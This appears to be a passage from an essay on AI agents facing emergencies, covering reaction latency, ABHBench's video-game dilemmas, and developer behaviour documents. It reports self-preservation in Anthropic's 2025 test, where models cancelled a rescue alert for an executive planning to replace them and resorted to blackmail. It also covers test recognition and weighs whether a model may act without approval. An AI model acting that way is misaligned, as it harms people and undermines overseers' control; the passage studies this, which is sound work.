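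*Late but Valuable* (2026) cites evidence that the delay from longer reasoning can outweigh the benefit of better reasoning. In Gaia2, a set of tasks with a simulated clock, models performed worse in time-sensitive scenarios at higher reasoning effort than at lower. The paper also cites work in which reasoning models under time pressure broke off their reasoning and gave wrong answers.

Language models are too slow for the road case. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) measured how long several models took to handle a command to a humanoid robot. The median was between 3.7 and 5.9 seconds for three models on remote servers, and a small model on a local computer took at least 1.26 seconds. One of the safety checks allowed half a second. At 70 mph, a car covers about 39 metres in 1.26 seconds and 138 metres in 4.4 seconds. The paper concludes that simple monitors on board the robot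 must enforce any limit that depends on fast reactions, much as the wheel-slip check did in the Cruise taxi, and that the language model should handle only decisions that can be made at the pace of a conversation.

A model also cannot reliably track how much time passes while it writes. In the timed negotiations of *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), agents adapted poorly to a deadline when the instructions stated it only once. Telling them at every turn how many seconds remained worked less well than a vague reminder at every turn to act with urgency. Even with the countdown, agents often failed to adjust their strategy to the time left.

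Many emergencies are slower than a car crash, though. Suppose the chemical leak will reach a stream in 40 minutes and the legal review takes three hours. Reasoning for 26 seconds uses about 1% of the available time, so the agent can easily consider the people downstream. Waiting for approval, however, would take longer than the agent has. Lack of time might therefore be a reason to act without approval, but it isn't a reason to ignore the people downstream.

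### A video game with the clock stopped

In *ABHBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed 12 models in scenes from *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game whose heroes are androids with human owners. These scenes are closer to a human emergency than the leak is, because the android a model plays can cease to exist. The researchers scored the choices from 0 to 1 for avoiding harm to humans, obeying orders and preserving the android.

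In one chapter, an owner in a drug-fuelled rage threatens a young girl and orders his household android to stay where it is. GLM-4.5V went to protect the girl every time, and GPT-4o mini did so in 9.7% of cases. GPT-4.1 also went to protect her, but it then took the owner's gun and made choices that led to his death. Because the owner is also human, GPT-4.1 scored lower on harmlessness than GLM-4.5V.

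As a baseline, choosing at random scored 0.59 for harmlessness and 0.51 for self-preservation. Seven of the 12 models did better on harmlessness and 10 did better on self-preservation, mostly by small margins. Models that made different choices then faced different scenes, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. Reasoning had no consistent effect. Extended thinking lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's harmlessness from 0.63 to 0.59 and raised its self-preservation from 0.48 to 0.54, but the reasoning model o3 had the second-highest harmlessness score.

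Some of the scoring is open to dispute. In another scene, an inventor offers the android information that could protect humans if it shoots his android assistant. Li and colleagues count shooting her as harmless and refusing as harmful. Many people would say the reverse, especially if they thought of the assistant as a person. The models' choices also varied with the presentation. GPT-4.1 mini shot her every time in a short written version and never in the game, and nine of the 12 models behaved significantly differently between the two.

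The original game gives players a few seconds to make most of its moral choices. Li and colleagues paused the countdown while a model was responding, because most models couldn't have answered in time. Their results therefore cover conflicts between harm, obedience and survival, but not how models behave under time pressure. The 12 models tested all date from 2025 or earlier.

### The cancelled rescue

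Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the best-known test of this kind in June 2025. Its researchers gave models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email and other systems. In the most extreme scenario, an executive who intended to replace the model was trapped in a room where he would soon die, and the model could cancel the automatic alert that would bring rescuers. Many of the models cancelled it in at least some runs.

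Unlike a car's software, these models, trained on human writing, behaved as if they had a self to preserve. In the terms used here, cancelling the alert gives the executive's life no weight. Anthropic stressed that the scenario was highly contrived. The scenario gave the model a motive, an opportunity and few other ways to avoid replacement, and the company knew of no such case in real use. The results also depended on details that shouldn't matter. Libert and colleagues cite a finding from the same research: calling the agent "the AI system" instead of giving it a name changed its rate of blackmail more than removing the conflict over its goals did.

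Anthropic has since reported much lower rates of such behaviour in its newer models. Part of the improvement may come from models recognising the test, which is hard to rule out once a scenario has been published. Libert and colleagues had the same problem with the insider-trading scenario, which other researchers had published. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never made the illegal trade in 27,000 trials with altered wording, but this may reflect either a firm disposition against it or a learned refusal specific to that scenario.

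### What developers tell their models to do

Developers also publish documents describing how their models should behave, and they use these in training. Anthropic released a new version of its constitution in January 2026, and OpenAI has revised its Model Spec several times. A model learns to follow its document and may fail to, so the document doesn't work like the hard limit in a car's planner.

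Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec largely agree about what a model should say when a life is at risk, whether the user's or someone else's. Under the constitution, Claude should always direct people to emergency services or give basic safety information, even if the business deploying it has limited it to other subjects. Under the Model Spec, models should respond to signs of danger with safety advice, and urge people to get emergency help if the danger is imminent.

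Claude's constitution and the Model Spec both call for much more caution about acting without approval. The constitution says Claude should raise concerns, seek authorisation or decline to continue rather than take drastic action on its own. It adds that stopping for human confirmation is usually most worth the delay just before a potentially destructive step. The Model Spec says agents should stay within an agreed scope and not make themselves enforcers of law or morality. Anthropic's reasons are that a model often knows little about the wider situation, can't easily check what it reads, and may be the target of deception, and that many copies of it could make the same mistake at once.

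In the case of the leak, both documents seem to imply that the agent should warn the manager, the engineer and anyone else it may contact, and urgently ask for permission, rather than enter a forbidden code. This is sensible if the alarm might be false or the "engineer" an impostor, but it could be the worst choice available if the leak is real and no one replies. Waiting out of respect for human control would then leave the children at the school in as much danger as ignoring them would.

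The company can settle much of this before a leak happens. It could authorise the agent to enter the code if two sensors confirm the leak and no manager answers within five minutes. The agent's instructions would then no longer conflict with the neighbours' safety, and several of the models that Libert and colleagues tested handled the leak correctly once they had clear permission. The company would still need to test the rule under many wordings and use a simpler system for any step that must happen within a second.
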